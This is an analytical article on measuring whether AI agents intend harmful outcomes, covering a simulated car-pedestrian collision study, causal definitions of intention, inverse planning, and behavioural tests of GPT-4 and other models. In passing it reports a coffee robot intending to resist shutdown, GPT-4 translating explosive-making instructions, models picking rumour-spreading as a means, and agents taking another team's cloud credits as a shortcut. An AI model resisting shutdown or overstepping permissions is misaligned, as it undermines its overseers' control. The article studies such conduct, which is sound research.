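The investigation starts from an observed trace that ends in the target set, such as the states leading up to a collision. The procedure is:

1. Compute the agency and the quotient of the observed trace.
2. Stop with a verdict if both scores cross the thresholds set in advance.
3. Otherwise, generate a batch of counterfactual scenarios, score them, and average the results with those of all earlier traces.
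4. Go back to step 2 with the new averages. If the number of scenarios has reached a preset limit, stop and report insufficient evidence.

A counterfactual scenario is a trace, so some action must be able to lead from each state to the next, though not necessarily the action the agent would choose. The investigator can therefore put a cautious driver on a path that ends in a collision and compute, at each state, how likely a collision would be if this driver took over from there.

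### Where the scenarios come from

One way to get changed scenarios is to ask an expert. For a car that hit a pedestrian, Cano Córdoba and colleagues suggest asking what would have happened if the car had driven more slowly, the pedestrian had been visible earlier, or the road had been in a different condition. Someone then has to translate each question into a trace of the MDP. This method takes the most work, but the expert can pick the questions that matter to the case.

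If the model describes each state by separate variables, such as the car's speed and the slipperiness of the road, the expert only has to say which variables to change and how far, and a program samples values within those ranges. The 2023 paper and the thesis differ on which variables to change. In the paper, the program changes the "integral" variables, which include the car's position. But the paper's formula gives every changed variable a single value for the whole trace, so the car would never move. In the thesis, Cano Córdoba instead keeps the integral variables, which are now the movements of the car and the pedestrian, as they were. The program changes the "peripheral" variables, which are constant during the event, such as the amount of water on the road. The experiment described below fits the thesis's version.

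The third method requires a distance, a number for how different two states are. The program looks for traces in which every state lies within a chosen distance of the corresponding state in the observed trace. If nobody has defined a distance, one can derive it from the MDP, roughly by treating two states as close when the same actions have similar consequences in both. Such distances take a lot of computation and make it harder to explain why two states count as similar.

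Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), several of whom also worked on the quotient, rely entirely on the expert in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*. They do so partly because they think it may be extremely hard to define a distance that captures the nuances of a complex program and its surroundings. Their tool translates the agent's program code into logic, and a solver proves whether the agent might, or certainly would, take some action in a given situation. The investigator uses each answer to choose the next question and decides when to stop. The tool needs no transition probabilities, because the questions concern only the agent's decisions, not their results.

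Their example is a car that enters an intersection without the right of way because another car is signalling a turn. The other car goes straight on and they collide. Two questions distinguish three kinds of driver that would all have acted in the same way:

| Driver | Could a different signal have made it stay put? | Had it arrived first, with the other car not signalling a turn, would it have waited? |
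|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Yes | No |
| Impatient | No | No |
| Seeking a crash | No | Yes |

The crash-seeking driver waits in order to lure the other car into its path. Neither question requires the changed scenario to end in a crash.

### The car and the pedestrian

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested the loop on a simulated accident. A car driving along a 60-metre street with a crosswalk hits a crossing pedestrian. A parked truck blocks the car's view, and part of the road is slippery. At each step the car brakes, accelerates or coasts, at speeds of up to 5 metres per second. Braking and accelerating normally change the speed by 1 or 2 metres per second, but may have no effect on the slippery stretch. The pedestrian moves one metre in any direction or stands still, and tends to use the crosswalk and avoid the car. The MDP has about 120,000 states and 400,000 transitions. The comparison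 set excludes policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres.

On the observed trace the car had a quotient of 0.73 and an agency of only 0.18, so the evidence was insufficient under the usual thresholds (0.5 for agency, 0.25 and 0.75 for the quotient). The program then varied the circumstances:

| Variable | In the accident | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the slippery stretch | 20 m | 10 to 30 m |
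| End of the slippery stretch | 45 m | 35 to 55 m |
| Slipperiness (1 means not slippery) | 2.5 | 1 to 4 |
| Pedestrian's disregard for the car (0 to 1) | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Truck blocks the view | Yes | Yes or no |

It drew scenarios uniformly from these ranges in batches of five. Both scores rose with every batch (the figures from 6 traces onwards are averages over five runs):

| Traces, including the observed one | Quotient | Agency |
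|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

After analysing 21 traces, which took a little over five minutes, Cano Córdoba and colleagues concluded that the car showed evidence of intentionally hitting the pedestrian. The quotient had passed its threshold with the first batch, and the remaining batches only raised agency.

The rise in agency is puzzling. If the reported agency is a plain average over traces, as the paper defines it, then agency averaged about 0.36 in the first five scenarios and about 0.57 in each later batch. Uniform sampling from fixed ranges should not produce such a jump, and neither the paper nor the thesis explains it.

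Cano Córdoba and colleagues then compared this driver with two others on the same accident. In the thesis, Cano Córdoba says that the trace and the driver under investigation were made by hand. That driver heads for the end of the street and hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance. Of the other two, one is reckless and ignores the pedestrian's position, and the other is cautious.

| Driver | Traces used | Quotient | Agency | Verdict |
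|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian if it can | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Intentional |
| Reckless | 100 (the limit) | 0.53 | 0.64 | Insufficient evidence |
| Cautious | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Non-intentional |

The three drivers were almost impossible to tell apart on the observed trace, but they differed clearly in a single scenario with high agency. Agency was generally highest when the road was least slippery, the truck was gone and the pedestrian was careful.

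### How much the study shows

The scores match the way the drivers were built, but this is an easy check that any such method should pass. A driver programmed to hit pedestrians comes close to maximising the probability of a collision, which is what the quotient measures. Cano Córdoba says that the experiment only showcases the method, and that a more thorough validation would compare the scores with people's impressions of what different agents intend. Nobody collected those impressions for this study. It would also be informative to score drivers whose goals the investigators did not know, or a driver that caused the accident through a programming error.

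The study's definition of a collision also contains what is probably a misprint. In both the paper and the thesis, a collision occurs when the car and the pedestrian are within 5 metres of each other along the road *or* across it. The street is only 15 metres wide in the model, so about 64% of the possible combinations of crosswise positions would count as a collision, even with the pedestrian 50 metres ahead. Passing a pedestrian on the far side of the street would also count. Replacing "or" with "and" would make the collision zone a square around the car, though it would still count some near misses as collisions.

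If the experiments used "or", the scores are closer to measuring how often the car meets a pedestrian than how often it hits one. The cautious driver's low quotient makes "or" less likely, since collisions defined this way would be hard to avoid without stopping well short of the pedestrian. The study's code is public, so a reader could check.

Two years after the paper, the thesis still presents the same accident, calls it a toy example, and leaves applying the method to trained agents in difficult environments for future work. Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2026), in *The structure of intentional action*, take a different approach, though they also treat intention as a matter of degree, measurable from behaviour. They propose five measures, including how well an agent's past actions predict its next one and how much its surroundings predict only when taken together. These measures need no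 target set, but without one they cannot be used to determine whether a car was trying to hit someone. Pandžić and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested their proposal, and do not discuss the quotient.

### Scenarios that all end in harm

When the program varies state variables, it keeps only traces that end in the target set. In the car study, every trace meets this condition because a collision depends only on positions, and the car and the pedestrian take the same path in every scenario. The rule keeps the analysis close to the accident but leaves out every case where the agent could have caused harm and did not.

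Suppose a car yields to pedestrians everywhere except at one crossing, where a fault makes it accelerate. Every scenario replays that crossing, so the quotient may be high. It describes how the car behaved in situations like the accident, but it is poor evidence that the car was seeking a collision, because a car seeking one would presumably also have tried elsewhere.

The rule also makes it harder to recognise a driver that waits for an opportunity to hit someone. Cano Córdoba expects a driver that wants to hit a pedestrian to wait until the pedestrian is vulnerable, and so to behave very differently from a reckless driver while the pedestrian is still far from crossing. Scenarios in which the pedestrian stays away from the road would test this directly, but the sampled scenarios never change the pedestrian's path. An expert could add them, as Judson and colleagues do when they ask whether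 their car would have waited. Another remedy is to score all the states near the target, whether or not they lie on a path to it.

In both the paper and the thesis, the formula for the distance method instead requires the last state of the *observed* trace to be in the target set. This is true from the start, so the method, read literally, allows scenarios without harm. That is probably another slip, but it makes for a better rule.

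### Stopping when the scores cross the line

The loop checks the averages after every batch and stops as soon as they cross the thresholds, so a random fluctuation can trigger a verdict at any of several checks. Suppose that agency is high enough and that the quotients of an agent's scenarios follow a normal distribution with mean 0.72 and standard deviation 0.1. With unlimited scenarios, the agent's average would stay below the threshold of 0.75. The average of 20 scenarios exceeds 0.75 about 9% of the time, so an investigator who always scores 20 would reach the wrong verdict in about 9% of cases. The average of the first five exceeds 0.75 about 25% of the time, so an investigator who checks after five and stops if the threshold has been crossed would reach the wrong verdict in at least 25% of cases.

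This probably did not affect the comparison of the three drivers. The final quotients for two of them were far from the nearest threshold, and Cano Córdoba and colleagues also plotted 100 scenarios for each driver, which showed the same separation. When a quotient is closer to a threshold, the investigator could fix the number of scenarios in advance or use a statistical test designed for repeated checks.

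The choice of scenarios can also determine whether agency reaches its threshold. Cano Córdoba and colleagues allow the investigator to favour traces with high agency, which are common on dry roads with a clear view. The average can then pass 0.5 even though the agent had little influence in the accident. In the car study, agency in the accident itself stayed at 0.18. The verdict therefore describes how the policy behaves in similar situations where it has more control, and is weaker evidence about the accident when those situations differ more from it.

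### Thresholds and standards of proof

The method is meant for use after harm has occurred. The law usually punishes intended harm more severely than accidental harm, a distinction Judson and colleagues illustrate with a remark by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes that "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked." Courts cannot replay a person's thoughts, so they ask whether the facts are consistent with acting on purpose. Judson and colleagues propose treating a program the same way. The finding would help assess the responsibility of whoever built or deployed it. They leave open how the law should treat a car that appears to intend harm only because of a software fault, when its maker's documents show the opposite aim.

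If the thresholds follow legal standards of proof, as Cano Córdoba suggests, they will differ between proceedings. A criminal conviction typically requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, whereas many civil cases require only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the claim is more likely true than not.

The choice of upper threshold affects the results even among the three drivers. At 0.9, the evidence against the driver built to hit the pedestrian would be insufficient, and at 0.5, the reckless driver would count as intentional.

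However, a quotient above the threshold of 0.75 does not mean that the court can be 75% sure of guilt. To work out the probability of guilt, we would need to know how often different kinds of agents cross the threshold. Suppose that 90% of cars built to hit pedestrians cross it, and so do 10% of all other cars. Crossing it then multiplies the odds that a car was built to hit pedestrians by nine. If only one car in 100 was built that way, the probability after a high score is still only about 8%, which is too low even for a civil case. Nobody has measured these rates for real systems, and we cannot estimate them from three handmade drivers.

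### Recklessness in the middle of the scale

The reckless driver's quotient settled at about 0.53, near the middle of the scale, as Cano Córdoba expected. A driver that ignores the pedestrian neither seeks the collision nor avoids it. In some scenarios its speed makes a collision more likely, and in others its speed takes the car past the crosswalk before the pedestrian steps out. Over a varied set of scenarios, these effects can average out to a quotient near the middle. The exact value depends on the mix of scenarios as well as on the driver.

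Criminal law often distinguishes recklessness, which is knowingly taking a risk, from negligence, which is failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed. The quotient cannot distinguish the two, because the MDP does not represent what the agent believes. A negligent or faulty agent, such as one that misreads a road sign, can score as intentional if it behaves exactly as an intentional agent would.

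A middling quotient also doesn't prove indifference. On the short route, the delivery robot's quotient for breaking the vase is 0.56 with an agency of 0.90, so the investigator needs more evidence. Suppose someone moves the vase so that the short route breaks it with probability 0.10 and the long route with probability 0.60, and nothing else changes. A robot that ignores the vase still takes the short route, so its quotient falls to 0 and its average over both scenarios is 0.28. A robot that takes whichever route is more likely to break the vase switches to the long route and has a quotient of 0.56 in both scenarios.

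Neither average crosses a threshold, so the loop would report insufficient evidence for both robots. But the second robot has changed its route to stay near the vase, which lowers its chance of delivering the parcel from 0.95 to 0.90. The average doesn't show this change because it measures only how likely the vase was to break in each scenario, not whether the robot's choice depended on where the vase stood.

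## Telling an aim from a side effect

Reachability scores do not show whether the robot chose its route partly because it would break the vase. Logicians who study intention face a related difficulty, which *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) describes as the problem of side effects. People do not intend everything they foresee, yet many formal logics imply that an agent who intends one thing also intends whatever it believes to be equivalent.

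### Would another action have been just as good?

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a definition of intention based on reasons. An agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would become just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If the insurance money were certain to come anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to collect the money. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so its destruction is a side effect. This test matches what lawyers call direct intent. The law also recognises indirect intent, which covers almost certain side effects, so Bob may still be guilty of intentionally destroying the car.

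The definition has two refinements for actions with several aims. Suppose Alice donates to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and no one of these would be enough on its own. If she were guaranteed only the deduction, keeping the money would still be worse than donating it, so the definition allows the investigator to guarantee several outcomes together. Every outcome in the set must be needed, which excludes the charity's newsletter that Alice also receives.

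The other refinement excludes outcomes that the agent wanted but that came about by luck. For example, a spy might send a signal to lure a submarine into a minefield. If the signal gets lost and the submarine sails into the minefield anyway, the spy wanted this outcome but did not intentionally cause it. The definition therefore applies to an outcome in particular circumstances.

### The causal influence model

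To make this precise, Ward and colleagues use a structural causal influence model, a graph with three kinds of variables: the agent's decision, chance variables for what happens in the world, and utility variables for what the agent values. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. For every variable except the decision, a function computes its value from the variables with arrows into it and a random input. The decision can be the choice of a whole policy, so the model also covers MDPs.

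A setting is one full set of random inputs. It fixes all the randomness in a run, so the policy determines everything else. An investigator can then ask whether, with the same random inputs, the robot would have arrived if it had taken the long route. The transition probabilities of an MDP are not enough to answer this, because they do not show whether the two routes fail under the same settings.

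An agent with policy π intentionally causes an outcome in a setting if the comparison set (a "reference set" in the paper) contains an alternative policy π̂ for which two conditions hold:

1. The expected utility of π is no higher than that of π̂ would be if certain variables, in certain settings, had the values they would have had under π. The outcome and the setting in question must be among them.
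2. No smaller selection of variables or settings would be enough.

Ward and colleagues proved that an agent that intentionally causes an outcome must be an actual cause of it, according to the agent's own model of the world. So an agent cannot intend an outcome it believes it cannot affect.

They also proved that an outcome can be intended only if the graph has a path of arrows from the decision through the outcome to a utility variable. If only arrival affects the robot's utility, no arrow leads from the vase to the utility, so we can rule out an intention to break the vase from the graph alone. For any graph with such a path, some choice of functions and probabilities makes the outcome intended, so a path shows only that intention is possible.

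### Two robots on the same route

Suppose the delivery robot receives a utility of 1 for arriving and nothing for breaking the vase. A second robot receives the same utility for arriving, plus 0.2 if the vase breaks. Both prefer the short route. The table compares the short route with the long route, after giving the long route some of the short route's results.

| Long route gets the short route's result for | Arrival only: short | Arrival only: long | Arrival and breakage: short | Arrival and breakage: long |
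|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.07 | 0.92 |
| The vase | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Arrival | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.07 | 1.07 |

For the first robot, guaranteeing arrival makes the long route just as good, while guaranteeing the breakage makes no difference, so it intends to arrive but not to break the vase. For the second robot, the long route becomes just as good only when both results are guaranteed, so it intends both. The definition therefore assigns the two robots different intentions, even though they behave identically and have the same quotient for the vase.

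This is possible only because we know what each robot values. An investigator usually doesn't know what an agent values, and for a trained policy that is often the point in dispute.

The requirement to use as few settings as possible has an odd consequence. Suppose the long route works in 90% of runs, and the short route works in those runs and another 5%. Guaranteeing arrival in that 5% is enough to make the long route as good as the short one. If the long route is the only alternative, the first robot therefore intentionally causes its arrival only in that 5% of runs, not in the 90% in which it would have arrived either way. If the comparison set also includes staying put, the robot intentionally causes its arrival in all 95%, so the answer, like the quotient, depends on the comparison set.

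### Outcomes sought as means

An instrumental goal is an outcome that an agent pursues because it helps to achieve something else. Ward and colleagues give the example of a robot that fetches coffee. To do so, it must get beans, operate the espresso machine and resist any attempt to switch it off before it has finished. It needs the beans only to make the coffee. If they were certain to be there, a plan that skipped getting them would be just as good, so the robot intends to get them. By the same reasoning, it intends to resist being switched off.

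The comparison set has to include these shortened plans. Even if the beans are guaranteed, doing nothing is not as good as acting, because someone still has to make the coffee.

By the same reasoning, breaking the vase can be a means rather than a side effect. If the vase blocked the only doorway and the robot had to smash it to get through, the robot would intend to break it even if it valued only arriving. But this depends on how the investigator draws the graph. If moving the vase out of the way and breaking it are separate variables, and only the first opens the doorway, the robot intends to move the vase and the breakage is a side effect.

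### What the definition takes from earlier work

Ward and colleagues built on a definition from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). That definition already included the comparison set, the rule against superfluous variables and the idea of guaranteeing an outcome under another action. It also had the doorway problem, which shows up in a version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where hitting one person will stop it. Under this definition, whoever diverts the trolley intends the hit but not the death if the model has a separate variable for each, and intends the death if a single variable stands for both.

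Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention in two steps. They first identify the variables the agent intends to affect, such as whether a patient survives an operation. The intended result is then the best one the agent considers possible. So a surgeon whose patient dies intended to affect whether the patient survived, but did not intend the death.

The second step fails when the agent can't control whether the best outcome happens. Ward and colleagues describe a program that recommends videos and gets utility when the user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the program more utility than anything it can achieve itself. Under the earlier definition, the program intends only this outcome, not the ordinary viewing that its recommendations cause. They avoid this by guaranteeing particular outcomes in particular settings. When the user falls asleep, the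 recommendation makes no difference, so the program does not intentionally cause that outcome.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who studies to get good grades and a job. Studying lowers the student's utility by 1, while the grades and the job each raise it by 10. Good grades lead to the job, so guaranteeing the grades also secures the job. Their definition therefore treats the job as superfluous and counts it as unintended, though it is half of what the student wants. They solve this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring. The later definition has the same rule against superfluous variables, so it also counts the job as unintended.

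A large comparison set can also make us miss an aim. Suppose we also compare the second robot's short route with ramming through. Once arrival is guaranteed, ramming is worth 0.95 + 0.20 = 1.15, more than the short route's 1.07. Guaranteeing arrival alone is therefore enough to make another action at least as good. If the rule against superfluous variables covers every alternative, it implies that the robot does not intend to break the vase, even though ramming is better only because it is certain to break it.

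Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner faced this problem in an example where a philanthropist chooses between two programmes. They addressed it by comparing the chosen programme only with doing nothing, but they accept that people may disagree about the right comparison.

### Fixing an outcome and watching the policy

Applying the definition so far requires knowing the agent's beliefs and utility, which are hard to establish for a trained policy. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) applies Duff's legal account of intent to agents that learn which actions lead to reward without building a model of the world. Duff's account requires a person to want a result, believe that the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. A reward could stand in for wanting, and what the agent learned about its actions could stand in for belief, but the paper concedes that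 this may stretch the idea of belief too far.

Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural version that avoids the question. The investigator fixes an outcome in the environment at the value it had under the agent's policy and checks whether the policy changes. If the policy changes, and would not have changed had less been fixed, the agent intended the outcome. The investigator needs a causal model of the environment but does not need to know the agent's utility.

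Formally, this version applies to a policy oracle, a function that returns a policy for every altered environment. Ward and colleagues proved that this version agrees with the subjective one if the investigator's model of the environment matches the agent's and the oracle returns an optimal policy for every alteration. The oracle must also choose the original policy over an alternative only when the original is strictly better.

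*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses Ward's account of intent in a framework for deceptive AI and calls the account "behavioral rather than mentalistic". That description fits the oracle version but not the subjective one, which depends on what the agent believes. The framework also assesses intent at the level of design, based on why an algorithm has its structure. What a trained agent intends is a separate question, because the agent may pursue something its designers never wanted.

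### When the test misleads

The condition about ties matters for the delivery robot. If the parcel has the same 0.95 chance of arriving whichever of the three actions the robot takes, all three are equally good for a robot that values only arrival. A robot that follows a fixed rule will probably keep taking the short route, and the test will wrongly indicate that it did not intend the parcel to arrive. The theorem excludes such robots, but real ones may well behave this way.

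The investigator can break the tie by letting the robot stay put. Suppose every trip carries a penalty of 0.01. With the parcel's arrival guaranteed, staying is worth 0.95 and the short route 0.94, so a robot that values arrival has a reason to stay. This works only if the robot takes the penalty into account.

A robot won't react to a guarantee it doesn't notice. If a courier stands by to deliver the parcel whenever the robot fails, but the robot's sensors cannot detect the courier, the robot's policy receives the same input as before and returns the same action. A policy oracle receives the alteration as an input, but a trained policy receives only what the robot observes, so the investigator has to make the guarantee visible to the robot.

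A "parcel already delivered" sign may put the robot in a situation it never met in training. Its neural network might then choose the long route simply because the sign is unfamiliar, and under the test, this would count as evidence of intention. A useful control is an equally unfamiliar sign about something irrelevant, such as the delivery of someone else's parcel. If the robot changes its route for both signs, the change is weak evidence about its aim.

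The investigator could instead retrain the agent in the altered environment. This comes closer to a policy oracle, but it tests the reward and the training method rather than the policy that caused the damage.

The test handles the random walker better than the quotient did. The walker moves left or right with equal probability whatever the investigator fixes, so its policy never changes and the test finds no intention. The investigator has to compare action probabilities over many runs, because in a single run the walker might turn the other way by chance, which could be mistaken for a change in policy.

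It also helps to look at what the agent switches to. The second robot starts ramming once its arrival is guaranteed. If the behavioural test is applied strictly, this is evidence only that the robot intended to arrive, because guaranteeing its arrival was enough to change its policy. But the robot switched to the one action certain to break the vase, which is a good reason to investigate further.

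### The coin at the end of the level

Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural test to published results from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent avoids obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin placed at random. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect it wherever it was.

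Ward and colleagues conclude that the first kind of agent did not intend to get the coin and the second did. According to them, placing the coin directly in front of the agent guarantees that it gets the coin, and only the second kind then changes its behaviour. They note that checking every possible set of outcomes is infeasible, so the result for the first kind shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason on its own.

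The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment did not fix the outcome, as the definition requires. Langosco and colleagues put the coin at a random accessible location, which does not guarantee that the agent gets it. An investigator would have to give the agent the coin whatever it did, then see whether it still ran to the end. Moving the coin instead tests whether the agent follows it, which is still useful evidence.

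Success rates would have been a poor guide here. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the relocated coin in 59.13% of levels. A simple policy that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

### Language models

For language models, Ward and colleagues fixed outcomes by adding a sentence to the prompt. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 whether someone who might be having a heart attack should chew aspirin, and it told the user to call for help. When they added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural test, GPT-4's first answer was intended to get the user to seek help.

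In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit, stopped hinting when the user had already mentioned a banana, and kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple. The apple is a control because mentioning it changes the prompt without achieving the goal.

A third test shows that a prompt can change more than the outcome. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, this means GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the prompt named it, or that naming it shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. The answers alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

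These were single demonstrations. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) turned the test into a multiple-choice benchmark of 669 questions written by GPT-4. Each question offers two good answers, one neutral and two bad. A model passes if it picks a good answer and then, when told that the user has already followed that advice, switches to the other good answer or the neutral one. A model that guesses at random both times passes 16% of the time.

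| Model | Helpful intent, no examples | Helpful intent, two worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12% | 17% |
| Llama 2 70B | 35% | 86% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16% | 71% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 97% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85% | 96% |

Two examples probably showed GPT-3.5-turbo how to do the task rather than giving it a new aim, so a low score can reflect confusion instead of a lack of intention. A high score is ambiguous too, because a model may have learned only that good answers don't repeat advice the user has already followed. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice questions give a narrow view and that testing GPT-4 with questions it wrote is partly circular.

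They also tested for unethical instrumental goals in 915 scenarios. In one, a user wants a better job, and the model can suggest either an honest approach or spreading rumours about a superior. The model scores on this scenario if it first chooses the honest approach but switches to the rumours when told that the superior's job is the only suitable one. Random guessing would score 25%. GPT-4 scored 27%, GPT-3.5-turbo 38% and the Claude 3 models between 28% and 31%.

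Ward and colleagues conclude that no model consistently intended unethical means, but GPT-4 did not consistently avoid them either. Without the extra information, it chose the ordinary action in 82% of scenarios, so it was not guessing. With the information, it switched to the unethical action in about a third of those scenarios.

More recent work tests agents that carry out tasks instead of picking answers. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests ten models on seven office tasks on a computer, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking cloud credits from another team. Two versions permit the shortcut, but it is useful in only one of them, so comparing them shows whether usefulness affects the choice. In the causal graph, making the shortcut useless removes the path from the outcome to the agent's utility, whereas guaranteeing the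 outcome removes the decision's influence on the outcome.

Across all versions, the models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of them. When the official procedure was blocked, leaving the shortcut as the only way to complete the task, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline. Emphasizing the task's importance had no comparable effect. This pattern fits agents that use the shortcut as a means of completing the task, though Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that their label describes what an agent did, not why.

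## Searching for the goal when none has been named

Every test so far starts from a proposed target. Without one, an investigator could compute the intention quotient for every possible target set and keep the one with the highest, but many targets may tie. For example, the random walker on the ring had a quotient of 1 for three different cells. A better search compares how well the candidate goals explain the same behaviour.

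### Inverse planning

Inverse planning works backwards from an agent's actions to its goal. The investigator lists candidate goals, computes how a roughly rational agent would act for each, and finds the goal that makes the observed actions most likely. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed this as a model of how people interpret one another's behaviour, but the calculation works equally well for a robot.

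"Roughly rational" has an exact meaning here. Let Q(s, a, g) be the value of action a in state s for an agent with goal g. The agent chooses a with probability

P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′, g)),

where the sum runs over all available actions a′. The number β, called the inverse temperature, sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always takes the best action. Bayes' rule then turns these probabilities round:

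P(g | actions) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | s₁, g) × P(a₂ | s₂, g) × …

P(g) is the prior, the probability the investigator assigned to goal g before seeing any evidence. The sign ∝ means the results must still be divided by their total so that they add up to 1.

For the delivery robot, take two candidate goals, reaching the destination and breaking the vase, each worth 1. The value of an action is then its probability of achieving the goal. With β = 10, the formula gives these choice probabilities:

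| Goal | Short route | Long route | Ramming through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | 0.618 | 0.375 | 0.007 |
| Vase | 0.018 | 0.0001 | 0.982 |

The robot takes the short route. With equal priors, the probability that its goal is to reach the destination is 0.618 / (0.618 + 0.018) = 0.97. The probability is this high because a vase-breaker would almost certainly have rammed its way through instead.

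If ramming was never an option, the short route is the best choice for both goals. A robot trying to reach the destination would take it with probability 0.62, and one trying to break the vase would take it with probability 0.99, so the probability that the destination was the goal drops to 0.39. Breaking the vase becomes the more probable goal because the routes differ by only 0.05 in their chance of arriving but by 0.50 in their chance of breaking the vase. A noisy agent that cared only about arriving would often have taken the long route. Inverse planning, like the quotient, depends on what the agent could have done instead.

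### Two ways to get the wrong answer

The most probable goal is only the best of the candidates listed. Suppose we put all three actions back and add a third candidate, the goal of the robot from the previous section that values arrival at 1 and breakage at 0.2. A robot with this mixed goal would take the short route with probability 0.80, which is higher than for either simple goal. With equal priors, the mixed goal gets a probability of 0.56, the destination 0.43 and the vase 0.01. The single choice of route is now mild evidence that the robot values breaking vases, but only because we added the mixed goal to the list.

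The usual defence is to give complicated goals a lower prior. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe did this in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* for goals that require passing through a particular point on the way. In the robot's case, giving the destination a prior a third higher than the mixed goal's is enough to make it the more probable goal again. But the ranking then depends mainly on the prior, because the behaviour hardly distinguishes the two goals.

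The choice of β can distort the result even more. Suppose ramming is impossible and the robot takes the short route on ten deliveries in a row. If the investigator treats these as ten independent choices and keeps β at 10, the probability that the destination is the goal falls from 0.39 to about 0.01, because the model predicts that a robot that wanted only to arrive would take the long route on almost four of the ten trips. Yet a perfectly trained robot that values only arrival takes the short route every time. With β = 100, the probability is 0.48, and the ten trips provide almost no evidence about which goal the robot has.

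Trained policies are often deterministic, and ten identical choices by such a policy in the same state count as only one piece of evidence. The investigator should therefore observe the policy in different states instead of collecting more repetitions.

### How well the method matches human judgement

Baker and colleagues compared the method with people's judgements in three experiments. In the first, 16 people watched a dot move through a simple maze towards one of three marked places and rated at several points how likely each place was to be its goal. In some mazes a solid wall stood in the way, and in others the wall had a gap. When the dot went round a wall that had a gap, people thought it less likely to be heading for the place behind the gap, because it had not taken the shortcut.

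The best model in this experiment allowed the goal to change along the way, and its predictions correlated at 0.97 with the average ratings. A simple rule based only on the dot's latest move reached 0.96, because the two gave similar predictions on most paths. They differed where the latest move was ambiguous but the earlier path was not. In a second experiment, people judged what the goal had been at an earlier moment, and the model with changing goals again did best, at 0.95.

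In the third experiment, on intermediate goals, 23 participants saw up to four paths to the same end point and predicted the next one from a new starting place. If the paths kept making the same detour, people expected it again. A model that allowed one stop on the way had a correlation of 0.96 with their predictions, while a model with a single fixed goal had almost no correlation (−0.03). Baker and colleagues note that any path can be explained perfectly by adding enough stops. A repeated detour from different starting points is better evidence of an intermediate goal, because without one, each additional path would have to make the same detour by coincidence.

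These correlations show that people reason roughly in line with the formula, but not that their conclusions are true, since the experimenters drew the paths themselves and told the participants that the dots were intelligent aliens. Whether a trained policy has a goal at all, however, may be in dispute.

### From goals to reward functions

Inverse reinforcement learning works without a list of candidate goals. It searches for reward functions that would make the observed policy optimal or nearly optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who published early algorithms for this in 2000, pointed out that a reward of zero everywhere always fits, because it makes every policy optimal.

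The trouble remains if we exclude such trivial answers. Let arriving be worth 1 to the delivery robot and breaking the vase be worth b. The three actions then have these values:

- short route: 0.95 + 0.60b
- long route: 0.90 + 0.10b
- ramming through: 0.50 + 1.00b

The short route is at least as good as the long one if b is at least −0.1, and at least as good as ramming if b is at most 1.125. Every value in between fits the robot's behaviour exactly. At the lower limit, the robot would slightly prefer to keep the vase whole, and at the upper limit it would rather break the vase than deliver the parcel. If ramming is impossible, there is no upper limit, and the behaviour also fits a robot that values only breakage.

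To return an answer, an algorithm still needs a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. Ng and Russell suggested preferring rewards under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin, while penalizing large rewards. With arrival fixed at 1 and only a small penalty, this rule sets b to 0.44, the value at which the short route beats both other actions by the same margin. The algorithm would then report that the robot likes breaking vases, based only on the tie-breaking rule.

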